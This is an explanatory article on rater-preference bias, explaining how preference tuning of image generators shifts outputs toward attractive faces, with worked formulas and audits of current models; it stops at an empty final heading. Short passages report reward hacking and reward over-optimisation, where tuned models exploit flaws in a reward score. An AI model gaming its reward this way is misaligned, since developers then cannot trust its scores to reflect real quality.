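# Rater-preference bias: how training on human choices favours what people like over what is human-like

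## What is the difference between human-like and liked by humans?

Rater-preference bias is the shift of a generative model's outputs toward what raters like and away from the range of things people actually write, photograph or look like. Raters are the people, paid or volunteer, who compare or score a model's outputs. Training a model to win their comparisons is a different goal from training it to resemble real examples.

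Suppose someone assembles two sets of a thousand portraits to represent a town. They match the first set to the town's population, with the right shares of people over seventy and of people with crooked teeth, acne scars or very symmetrical features. For the second, they show voters pairs of portraits and keep only the winners. The voting does not preserve the town's proportions, so if voters lean even slightly toward youth and smooth skin, old and scarred faces will be rarer among the winners than in the town. Each portrait could still show a real resident, so the difference can be detected only by counting how often such features appear across the whole set.

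### What a base model aims at

A generative model is a program that trains on many existing examples, such as pictures or passages of text, and then produces new ones. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes the usual goal as taking samples from an unknown distribution and producing new samples that follow the same distribution, which specifies which outputs occur and how often. A language model is trained toward this goal by learning to predict the next fragment of text.

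Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in steps. *Spatially-Grounded Flow Matching* (2026) describes the training process, which gradually adds noise to real pictures until only noise remains and teaches a neural network to reverse this. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network's correction repeatedly. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, use 40 such steps when they generate images for training. The network also receives an encoding of the user's written prompt, which steers the result. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

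A half-noised portrait could have come from many originals, and it does not show which one. The network's best prediction is therefore an average over all the possible originals, with common ones counting for more. Following these averages from many noise samples produces pictures with the same distribution as the training pictures. Plain and handsome faces therefore both count in training, in proportion to how often they occur.

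A base model is a generative model trained only in this way. It learns to match its training data, and pictures collected from the web are not a representative sample of people, so even a perfect base model could over-represent good-looking people. But its training does not separately reward doing so.

### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning is any method that trains a model on raters' choices, either directly or through a scoring model built from them. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

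Developers first collect several outputs for the same prompt so that raters can compare them fairly. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with 10,000 prompts from real users and four to nine generated images for each.

Raters then choose, and the records of their choices are called preference data. In the ImageReward project, annotators scored each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for that prompt from best to worst. A ranking of *k* images contains up to *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so two months of work on 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 compared pairs. In other projects, users choose as they play. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a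 new one.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Training adjusts the network so that outputs raters chose tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected. In image generation, researchers often call this a human preference model. Its predictions are far from perfect, partly because taste varies. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues fitted to their data, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Random guessing scored 56.8%, and human annotators who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%. These results suggest that the reward model picks up a shared tendency in what people choose.

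Finally, developers train the generator toward high scores. In the Qwen system, the generator produces a group of images for each prompt, the reward models score them, and training makes the above-average images more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Too much of this training can lower image quality. When Xu and colleagues at Qwen applied it to all 40 denoising steps, it quickly led to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the score instead of improving the pictures), and quality fell within a few iterations. One common safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the base model's distribution. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, lets the model move further from the base model to raise its score.

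Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the raters' pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen output relative to the rejected one, using the base model as the reference point. *SAIL* (2026) describes Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, as optimising directly on human comparison data.

In both RLHF and DPO, raters compare one output with another for the same prompt. Nobody checks whether a thousand outputs, taken together, have the same proportions as a thousand real examples. The procedure ties outputs to those proportions mainly by keeping the model close to the base model.

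### The two targets

*Human-like* describes a whole distribution of outputs. For a given kind of prompt, a model is human-like to the extent that it produces each kind of output as often as that kind appears among real human examples. People also call a single output human-like, meaning that real examples like it are reasonably common.

*Liked* is a property of a single output. An output is liked to the extent that raters pick it over an alternative shown beside it for the same prompt. This can be averaged over everything a model produces, but the average doesn't measure variety. A generator that returned the same excellent portrait a thousand times could score near the top on being liked while failing almost completely at being human-like.

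An output can be human-like and disliked. A photograph of a real person with a plain face is about as human-like as an image can be. But in a user study reported in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), raters tended to rank attractive generated faces above less attractive real ones.

People can also like an output that differs from what people produce. Image generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Kirstain and colleagues observe that high settings tend to give more vivid images, which people usually find more pleasing but which are less like the photographs people take.

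The usual measures of the two targets differ in the same way as the definitions. Researchers have long measured closeness to real images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, then compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features. A lower FID means the two sets are closer. Because FID describes sets, it can't be used to judge which of two portraits is better, but a reward model such as PickScore can. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and the wording, and kept the image with the highest PickScore for each prompt. Human annotators preferred that image to an ordinary single output in 71.4% of comparisons.

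In another test, the same researchers ran three image generators at three guidance settings each and had people rank the images from these nine variants for 100 captions. Win rates according to PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with human win rates. For FID the correlation was −0.900, meaning that the variants whose images were closer to real photographs mostly lost.

That figure probably overstates the conflict. Much of the variation among the nine came from the guidance setting, which makes pictures both more vivid and less like photographs. In the ImageReward project, Xu and colleagues compared six generators after searching for the best guidance value for the FID test, and found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between FID and human judgement. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, found no significant difference in FID between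 images that users had picked and images they had passed over. They also point out that FID is crude, because the type of recognition network it uses responds more to texture than to shape, so a mangled hand may barely affect the score. The safest reading is that being liked and being human-like are separate quantities, and that increasing one can raise, lower or barely change the other, depending on what changes in the pictures.

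### Why developers tune for being liked

Base models are frustrating to use. A base language model continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. For base image generators, Xu and colleagues list failures to depict the right number of objects or the right relations between them, along with distorted, missing and duplicated body parts. They attribute these problems to noisy training data and to the gap between that data and the prompts users write. Wu and colleagues noted that users of early Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, generated many images and threw most of them away.

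An image of a person with a duplicated arm is neither liked nor human-like. When raters reject such images, preference tuning pushes the generator toward real anatomy, which makes its outputs more realistic in that respect. The same ratings can also favour pretty faces, and the training cannot separate the preference for correct anatomy from the preference for prettiness. The bias is easy to miss in large part because the tuned model is visibly better in other ways.

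A more general reason is that developers often cannot write down what they want. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says the field uses preferences when a task has no right answer, such as deciding which of two poems is better. He adds that judging answers is far easier than producing them, so people can reliably pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

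Preference tuning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's Elo rating from 1115 to 1193 in a public arena where users vote between anonymous pairs of images. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 78-point lead would be expected to win about 61% of head-to-head votes. On the Qwen-Image-Bench test, the score for following the prompt rose from 57.64 to 59.28 out of 100, and the score for real-world fidelity rose from 47.54 to 51.83. The judge in that test is a model trained on labels from 80 professional artists, so these scores also depend partly on taste.

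Developers sometimes deliberately train a model to produce what people like. Xu and colleagues state that the portrait reward model in the Qwen system targets facial attractiveness along with realistic skin and hair, and their annotators scored portraits with that in mind. In this system at least, better-looking people are an intended result of the tuning.

### History

RLHF predates both chatbots and image generators. According to Manning's *Introduction* to the method, its early applications were in control problems where the aim was hard to specify, and ChatGPT made it widely known. The standard early reference is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In 2022 OpenAI applied RLHF to a large language model in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

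Work on human preferences moved quickly to images in the spring of 2023. In March, Wu, Sun and colleagues released the first Human Preference Score (HPS), fitted to 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where people were generating images. ImageReward followed in April and Pick-a-Pic, with more than half a million examples, in May. In June, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, reported 798,090 choices from 57 contractors. They included real photographs among the images to compare, so some of the choices were between a photograph and a generated image.

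According to Mannering and colleagues, most models on the best-known public leaderboard for open-weight image generators had gone through some form of preference tuning by October 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by side-by-side votes.

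## How does choosing between outputs change a model?

A single vote between two portraits changes a model very little. Preference tuning combines many votes into a score, then trains the model to produce outputs that score highly. This can turn a slight preference among raters into the near-total exclusion of the kind of portrait they choose less often.

In an invented example, a base model draws faces of which 20% are attractive, 60% average and 20% plain. Raters mildly prefer better-looking faces, choosing an attractive face over an average one, and an average face over a plain one, 60% of the time in each case.

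### From votes to scores

Most reward models rest on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here *a* and *b* are two outputs for the same prompt, P is the probability that a rater chooses *a*, and r(a) and r(b) are the outputs' scores, or rewards. P depends only on the difference between the scores, which the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for *a* gives nearly 100%.

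A 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If a plain face scores 0, an average face scores about 0.4 and an attractive one about 0.8. Under the rule, attractive faces should then beat plain ones 69% of the time.

Developers have to estimate the scores from recorded votes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out the usual method, which adjusts r to maximise the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same method for image generators.

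### From scores to a new distribution

The generator now trains to maximise its average reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times its distance from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here *x* is a possible output, p₀(x) is the base model's probability of producing it, and p*(x) is the probability after ideal tuning. The reward is r(x), β is the weight of the KL penalty, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each probability is the right-hand side for that output divided by the total over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same solution.

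With β = 1, plain faces keep a multiplier of 1, average faces get exp(0.4), or about 1.5, and attractive faces get 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The weights are then 0.20 for plain faces, 0.90 for average faces and 0.45 for attractive faces, which give shares of 13%, 58% and 29%. The shift is noticeable, but a user would still see plain faces regularly.

With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies every reward by ten before taking the exponential. The multiplier becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, for average faces and about 3,300 for attractive faces. Plain faces fall to roughly one in 3,500 outputs.

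| Procedure | Attractive | Average | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Tuned, β = 0.2 | 71% | 28% | 1.2% |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Best of 4, always taking the most attractive | 59% | 41% | 0.2% |

The raters' taste is equally mild in all the tuned rows, but the rows differ in how strongly the training optimizes for it. Someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time does best by betting on heads every time, and a model trained to win votes is in a similar position. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They conclude that the loss of variety is the correct solution to the problem developers set, so a better training algorithm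 would only reach it more reliably.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the base model in the formula as a prior belief about what outputs should look like, and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 in the example is therefore not comparable with a β of 0.1 in a published system. The example also assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, which real training usually does not.

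A KL penalty also does less to prevent omission than its description suggests. It averages ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the outputs that the tuned model produces, so it heavily penalises producing things the base model almost never produced, but only lightly penalises dropping things the base model produced often. If the example model stopped drawing plain faces altogether and kept the other two classes in their old ratio, its KL distance would be ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, which is small by the standards of preference tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues show that even when the distance is measured in the opposite direction, the tuned model tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region if the penalty is weak.

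### Picking the best of several

A developer can also select for what raters like without retraining the model. In best-of-*n* selection, the model produces *n* outputs and the developer keeps the one that a rater prefers or a reward model scores highest.

Suppose the example model draws four faces and a rater always picks the most attractive. The rater picks a plain face only if all four are plain, which happens with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The rater picks an attractive face whenever at least one of the four is attractive, so attractive faces make up 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the selected pictures.

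This rater is far more consistent than the 60% raters. If a 60% rater picked from the four faces, with chances that follow the Bradley–Terry scores, the shares would be about 26%, 59% and 14%. But a reward model fitted to those raters' votes gives every attractive face a higher score than every average one. Software that keeps the top-scoring face will therefore choose an attractive face over an average one every time, although the raters would have done so only 60% of the time.

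*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL distance of best-of-*n* selection as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For four candidates that is 0.64, almost three times the KL distance from removing plain faces. For 60,000 candidates it is only about 10.

### Why imitation has a resting point and liking does not

One way to train an image model is to show a judge a real photograph and a generated picture and ask which is real. If the model draws too many attractive faces, an attractive face is more likely to be the fake. The judge can use that, so the model is corrected to draw fewer. If it draws too few, it is corrected to draw more. Once the model matches the data exactly, the judge can only guess, and there is nothing left to correct. Base models don't usually train against such a judge, but learning to reproduce the training distribution has the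 same end point.

Suppose the judge is instead asked which picture they like better. Even if the model matches reality perfectly, people will prefer some of its faces to others, so training on their votes will still push the model toward the faces they like. The votes don't correct the model when it overshoots either, because an attractive face still wins 60% of its comparisons with an average one even when 95% of the faces are attractive.

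Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a version of this for models that train on users' favourites. Their motivating example is Midjourney, a commercial image generator that offers four pictures for a prompt and lets the user enlarge one. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them. In their mathematical version, a user picks one of *K* outputs with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), the next model trains on the picks, and the cycle repeats.

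This cycle shifts a model away from the real distribution unless everything in that distribution scores the same. Each round raises the average of e^(r(x)) by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so a model with more varied scores can drift further. If users choose from very many candidates, *t* rounds of retraining are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/*t*, even though no one computes a reward. Ten rounds of choices with a mild 60% preference would therefore take the example model to 95%, 5% and 0.03%.

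Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used simulated picks to keep 2,500. When the picks favoured images that a classifier identified as aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the picks favoured images that the classifier could place confidently in any class. This reward did not specify a class, but the class proportions still grew steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. In the same way, a preference for clear, well-made pictures might shift who appears in them.

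Something other than the votes therefore has to stop the drift. A KL penalty stops it once a further step would add more to the penalty than to the reward, but where the model ends up depends on β and does not match the real distribution. Developers can also stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL distance as an implicit form of the same penalty. Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty had much the same effect on quality as early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

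Without either brake, the drift ends only when the reward saturates, meaning that all the outputs the model still produces score alike. In the example, this happens when all the faces are attractive. Real raters make finer distinctions, so saturation could come much later and leave much less variety. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which the model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output for each prompt.

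Training can favour one of two outputs even when both earn the same reward. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analysed reward maximisation under idealised conditions and found that outputs the model already produces more frequently receive larger updates. The more common of two equally good outputs can therefore increase its lead over the other while worse outputs remain. The reward does not restore the balance, and in their account a KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it.

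Adding real data to retraining cycles can have the same effect as a KL penalty. When Ferbach and colleagues trained on two real images for every picked image, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to users whose tastes change as they see more generated pictures. With only user-picked data, the system ends with a single winner, determined by an early advantage. It has one stable equilibrium instead if the share of reference data is large enough.

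These results describe idealised training. In actual generators, the effect depends on how far developers let the process run. Mannering and colleagues found that predicted attractiveness rose as they tuned two image models.

### Single outputs and whole worlds

Some critics of preference tuning argue that developers ask raters the wrong question. Raters choose between single outputs, but the critics think the more important choice is which whole range of outputs they would rather live with. For example, shoppers comparing televisions side by side tend to pick the brightest, so shops set the screens to be bright and vivid. But a person who picks the brighter screen may not want every film to look like that. Music producers made recordings louder for a similar reason, since a quiet track sounds dull after a loud one. The critics concede that developers can't ask raters about the whole range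 directly, because nobody could compare every possible training set.

They also regret the loss of calibration, the base model's match to the frequencies in its training data. Before tuning, someone could sample the example model, count the plain faces, and find that they make up about 20% of the data. After tuning at β = 0.1, the count would reflect the raters' taste and the developer's choice of β. In principle, one could recover the original share by reversing the formula, but at one plain face per 3,500 pictures, this would take a very large sample and accurate rewards.

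The argument is right about what the votes record. Pick-a-Pic's instruction, which Mannering and colleagues quote, was "Click the image you personally prefer". The answers don't show how many such images a person would want.

Whether this matters depends on the feature. If each output has a fixed value to people, whatever else the model produces, then the value of a model is the average value of its outputs, and a model that wins more single comparisons will usually be better. This is true of correct anatomy, because people want every portrait to have the right number of fingers. Single comparisons also suit a user who needs one good picture and will never see the rest.

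Pairwise choices are a poor guide to what people want when they care partly about the mix of outputs. A rater can prefer the more attractive face in every pair and still dislike the resulting set of faces. The mix matters to an illustrator who needs a crowd, a researcher who wants a realistic sample of faces, and a person who would like to see ordinary-looking people in advertisements.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines a preference between whole models, but builds it from the same comparisons, by sampling one output from each model, asking which people prefer, and averaging over many samples. By this measure, the example model tuned at β = 0.1 beats the base model about 59% of the time. The win rate is modest even though the tuned model has almost stopped drawing plain faces, and it doesn't show that change.

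The critics probably overstate how hard the larger question is. Comparing all possible training sets is impossible, but a developer choosing between two finished models could show raters a sheet of fifty outputs from each. Raters would then see at least the coarse differences in variety that they can't see when comparing single pairs.

### How pooling erases minority tastes

The example has so far treated the raters as one person with a mild preference, but the same votes could come from people who disagree strongly. If 60 out of 100 raters always choose an average face over a plain one, and the other 40 always choose the plain one, the average face wins 60% of the votes. It would win the same share if every rater chose it 60% of the time.

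A reward model trained only on the votes fits the same reward difference of 0.4 in both cases. At β = 0.1, the tuned model draws about 173 average faces for every plain one, up from three in the base model. The forty per cent of raters who wanted a plain face every time almost never get one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how each annotator can have a private reward function, while the usual method fits one function to everybody's choices. Small errors in how the method combines those choices can look harmless while the reward model is being fitted, then become large once a generator is trained hard against that model. More votes from the same population don't help, because they only estimate the same pooled reward more precisely.

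Even a mild penalty setting does not reproduce the raters' split. At β = 1, the ratio of average to plain faces is 4.5 to one, while the votes were split 1.5 to one. The formula multiplies the base model's ratio by the raters' ratio, so the result matches neither the data nor the votes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this mismatch preference collapse. If the base model almost never produces a response, it stays rare after tuning even when many raters want it. Replacing the KL penalty with another measure from the same family does not fix this.

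### Errors in the reward model

The effects described so far would occur even with a perfect reward model. Real reward models also make mistakes, and strongly optimising for an inaccurate score produces outputs that raters would not choose. This fault, called reward over-optimisation, is different from rater-preference bias, though both grow as training moves the model further from the base model.

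Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of errors in reward models. Instead of people, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of text responses, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Because the gold model's scoring never changed, any fall in the gold score had to come from errors in the smaller models.

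The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), beyond which the loss, b·d², grows faster than the gain from optimisation, a·d. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, but with a logarithm in the second term.

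Part of the explanation is that choosing high-scoring outputs also selects for random errors that raised their scores. Suppose a score is the sum of true liking and an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Among outputs that score two points above average, true liking is on average only one point above average. This makes the gains in true liking smaller than the gains in score but can't by itself make true liking fall, so the fall that Gao and colleagues measured must have some further cause.

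Skipping the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 as the judge, and found that win rates fit a curve of the same form as the one for reward models well. Smaller models, and those kept closer to the base model, relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

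In images, the errors differ from one reward model to another. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. One generator trained against HPSv2 produced excessive brightness, overly intricate detail and unnaturally vivid colours, which the paper describes as at odds with human taste. PickScore was instead biased towards dim light, simple composition and muted colours. This complicates the comparison with televisions on a shop wall, because both reward models were fitted to human choices yet had opposite biases. At least some of the glossy look of generated pictures may therefore come from a particular reward model rather than from what people like.

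The two faults call for different checks and repairs. If fresh raters dislike the tuned model's outputs, the reward model has probably gone wrong. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduced that error. If fresh raters like the outputs but plain faces are missing, the reward model may be working as intended. Making it more accurate would then match the outputs more closely to the raters' taste, and plain faces would still be missing.

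## Do image generators avoid plain and average-looking people?

When a prompt doesn't mention looks, current image generators tend to draw people whom raters find better-looking than people in photographs. There is less evidence on whether they also draw attractive people when a user asks for a "normal" person, and most of it is old. Requests for ugly people have had mixed results.

### When the prompt leaves looks open

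OpenAI acknowledged early, in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), that the image generator, since replaced by newer OpenAI models, by default produced people who matched "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty". They also tended to look white, female and young. OpenAI responded to the demographic skew by having ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts to specify a wider range of people. The card's section on body image illustrated the beauty default but did not measure it or offer a remedy.

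In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (October 2026), Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They asked each one for people facing the camera, such as a Korean female pharmacist or a Mexican male cook, without mentioning appearance. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, and some further prompts left out one of these terms. The researchers compared the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real people.

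Three programs scored every face for attractiveness. The two main ones, SCUT and MEBeauty, are named after the collections of human-rated faces they were built from. The third, used as a check, predicts whether a face would be labelled "attractive" in a set of celebrity photographs. Averaged over the generators, the generated faces scored higher than the photographs by 1.23 standard deviations under SCUT, 0.94 under MEBeauty and 0.43 under the third program. If the photographs' scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.23 means the average generated face scored higher than about 89% of the photographs.

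Alvero and colleagues also had 550 US adults rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. They cropped each face to an oval so that hair, clothes and background could not affect the rating. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher. Generated faces were also rated higher than photographs within each of six broad racial and ethnic groups, and among both men and women.

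| Source of faces | Average human rating (1–7) | Automated gap over photographs (standard deviations, average of three programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.10 | – |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 5.16 | 1.15 |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 4.91 | 0.65 |
| Midjourney v6 | 4.07 | 0.88 |
| Midjourney v7 | 4.67 | 0.77 |
| Midjourney v8 | 4.72 | 0.36 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 3.71 | −0.01 |
| Grok Image (xAI) | 3.68 | −0.22 |
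| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 3.47 | −0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.43 | 1.02 |

The gap in automated scores shrank with each new version from Midjourney and OpenAI, but the gap in human ratings fell only slightly for OpenAI and rose for Midjourney. The automated scores correlate only moderately with the human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), and SCUT fell just short of the 0.50 minimum that Alvero and colleagues had set in advance. They therefore rely on the human ratings for claims about what people find attractive, which seems right. The default persists in those ratings, though Google's models and Grok Image score much closer to photographs than the current models from OpenAI and Midjourney.

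Some generated faces may still be plain despite the higher average. Scores for the generated faces also varied more than those for the photographs, with 1.53 times the variance under SCUT and 2.79 times under MEBeauty. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 16% of the generated faces would score below the average photograph under SCUT and about 29% under MEBeauty, compared with half of the photographs. These figures pool 27 generators and many kinds of prompt, so the range from any one generator could be much narrower.

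The faces at the other end of the range are very attractive. Alvero and colleagues scored 14,917 profile pictures of professional fashion models and found that an average of 23% of generated faces across the two main programs scored higher than the median fashion model. The figure was 37% for faces generated from prompts for women. The fashion models still scored higher on average.

### Better-looking than whom?

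An attractiveness score reflects the taste of particular raters. The SCUT ratings came from observers in China, who judged Asian and Caucasian faces, while everyone in the human study by Alvero and colleagues lived in the United States. Of the two main programs, SCUT scored the generated men slightly above the generated women, while MEBeauty scored the women higher by almost a full standard deviation. Their scores agree much more closely in placing generated faces above photographs, so that result does not depend on a single standard of beauty.

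What counts as "average-looking" also depends on the reference population. The photographed people averaged 3.10 on the seven-point scale, so a face rated 4, the midpoint, was well above average for that group. A different set of photographs could have a different average. Under SCUT, generated faces scored 1.98 standard deviations higher than the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database, but only 0.06 higher than the photographs in the MEBeauty collection, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

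Alvero and colleagues describe their photographs as research collections, mostly from one called FairFace, and do not claim that any collection is a random sample of a population. An extra comparison with about 10,000 photographs of US adults found large gaps with the two main programs but a small gap in the opposite direction with the third. No one seems to have tested current generators against portraits of randomly chosen people yet, so the evidence that generated people look better than those in most research photographs is stronger than the evidence that they look better than the public.

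The choice of comparison can even reverse the answer. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate faces from prompts that asked for attractive people, asked for unattractive people, or didn't mention looks (the default). They used recognition networks to convert the images into lists of numbers, then measured whether each model's default faces were closer to its own attractive or unattractive ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1's default faces were closer to the unattractive set. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, default women had moved toward the attractive set, but default men had not.

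In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, however, the two main programs scored faces from both versions about one standard deviation above photographs. The results are compatible, because a model's default face can be plain compared with the other faces it can draw and still be better-looking than most photographed people.

Generators also make some groups look more attractive than others. In the same audit, faces from prompts for white people scored highest overall and those from prompts for Nigerians scored lowest. The scoring programs may favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also checked the scores for photographs. Under SCUT, white faces scored 0.23 points higher than Black faces in photographs and 0.61 points higher in generated images. Under MEBeauty, the gap grew from 0.38 to 0.74. A constant bias in the programs would have produced the same gap in both kinds of image. However,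 the programs may still raise the score more for the same improvement when the face is white.

### Requests for a "normal" person

In 2024, Washington Post reporters asked three image generators for "a full length portrait photo of a normal woman", according to Emma Haslett's account in the newsletter The Persistent. Every woman in the results was thin, and 98% had light skin. About 40% had wrinkles and grey hair, though Haslett describes them as attractive.

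The pictures were therefore more varied in age than in body shape or skin colour. Haslett reports no ratings of the faces, so whether they were attractive is a matter of impression. Body shape is easier to judge. No large population of women is uniformly thin, so the generators failed to draw normal women in at least that respect.

This test is out of date because developers have since released several generations of models. Alvero and colleagues asked for cooks and retail workers but never for someone "normal" or "average-looking", so their audit can't show whether those words work any better on 2026 models. It does show what models produce when a user leaves those words out and expects an ordinary person by default.

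Image generators can also fail to produce a single requested feature. *AI beauty*, an undated web page that appears to describe the same project as the Post's test, reports that requests for a woman with a wide nose produced realistically wider features in fewer than a quarter of the portraits. Many of the others lacked the requested feature or showed a distorted, cartoon-like face. This failure is more informative than getting a pretty woman from a request for a "normal" one, because it is easier to check whether a nose is wide than whether a woman looks normal.

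### Requests for unflattering features

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, tested many such features. They built a taxonomy of beauty that covered parts of the face, skin types and other attributes people use to describe looks. They drew on dermatology and trends in plastic surgery, and added broader items such as style and overall appearance. They asked GPT-4 for positive, negative and neutral adjectives for each attribute. Combining these with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" gave 1,496 short prompts, such as a man with deep wrinkles or a woman with narrow lips.

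The researchers used two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. F-Lite's developers say they trained it only on images marked safe for work. Each generator received every prompt twice, once in its original short form and once after a language model had expanded it into a longer description. This produced four images per prompt, or 5,984 in total.

Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK, all regular social media users aged 20 to 35, judged 1,200 of these images, with three people assigned to each image. They placed 86.5% of the images in the three lightest of six skin types and 74% in the 18 to 34 age range. They rated 22% in the upper half of a six-point scale for nudity or sexualised content. The answers did not differ significantly by pipeline or generator.

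The skin and age figures fit OpenAI's description of DALL·E 3, but they come from this set of prompts, some of which specified skin, hair or wrinkles. Dinkar and colleagues had no photographs for comparison and did not ask for a direct rating of attractiveness. Their closest questions were whether a picture looked as if it had a beauty filter and whether it looked "exaggeratedly ugly".

The researchers had expected the generators to avoid features that people consider undesirable. Across the whole set, however, images from negative prompts did not match their descriptions significantly worse than the others, and images of women from negative prompts matched best of all. Some individual images did fail. For example, some women who should have had narrow lips had full ones, and some men who should have had deep wrinkles had smooth skin. The researchers concluded that the evidence for their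 hypothesis was mixed.

Dinkar and colleagues' most striking claim is that prompts with "ugly" traits, such as a wide nose or frizzy hair, made images of men, women and non-binary people more sexualised. The type of prompt had a statistically significant effect on this rating, but the direction of the effect is less certain. They used statsmodels, a statistics package that normally reports the difference between two groups as the second average minus the first, but they interpreted the differences as the first minus the second.

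If their table kept the usual order, several conclusions would reverse. Negative prompts for women would have produced less sexualised images than neutral prompts, and images of women with negative traits would have matched their prompts worst. The researchers were surprised that raters found women from positive prompts more exaggeratedly ugly than women from neutral ones, and that result would disappear too. Checking the original data could settle this. Until then, neither the link to explicit content nor the finding about prompt matching is safe to rely on.

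Ordinary users may get fewer unflattering features than these tests suggest. Some open models accept a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture. Dinkar and colleagues did not use negative prompts in their experiment, but they quote one model's recommended list, which includes "ugly" alongside malformed limbs, so anyone who copies it is asking the generator to avoid ugliness.

### Requests for ugly people

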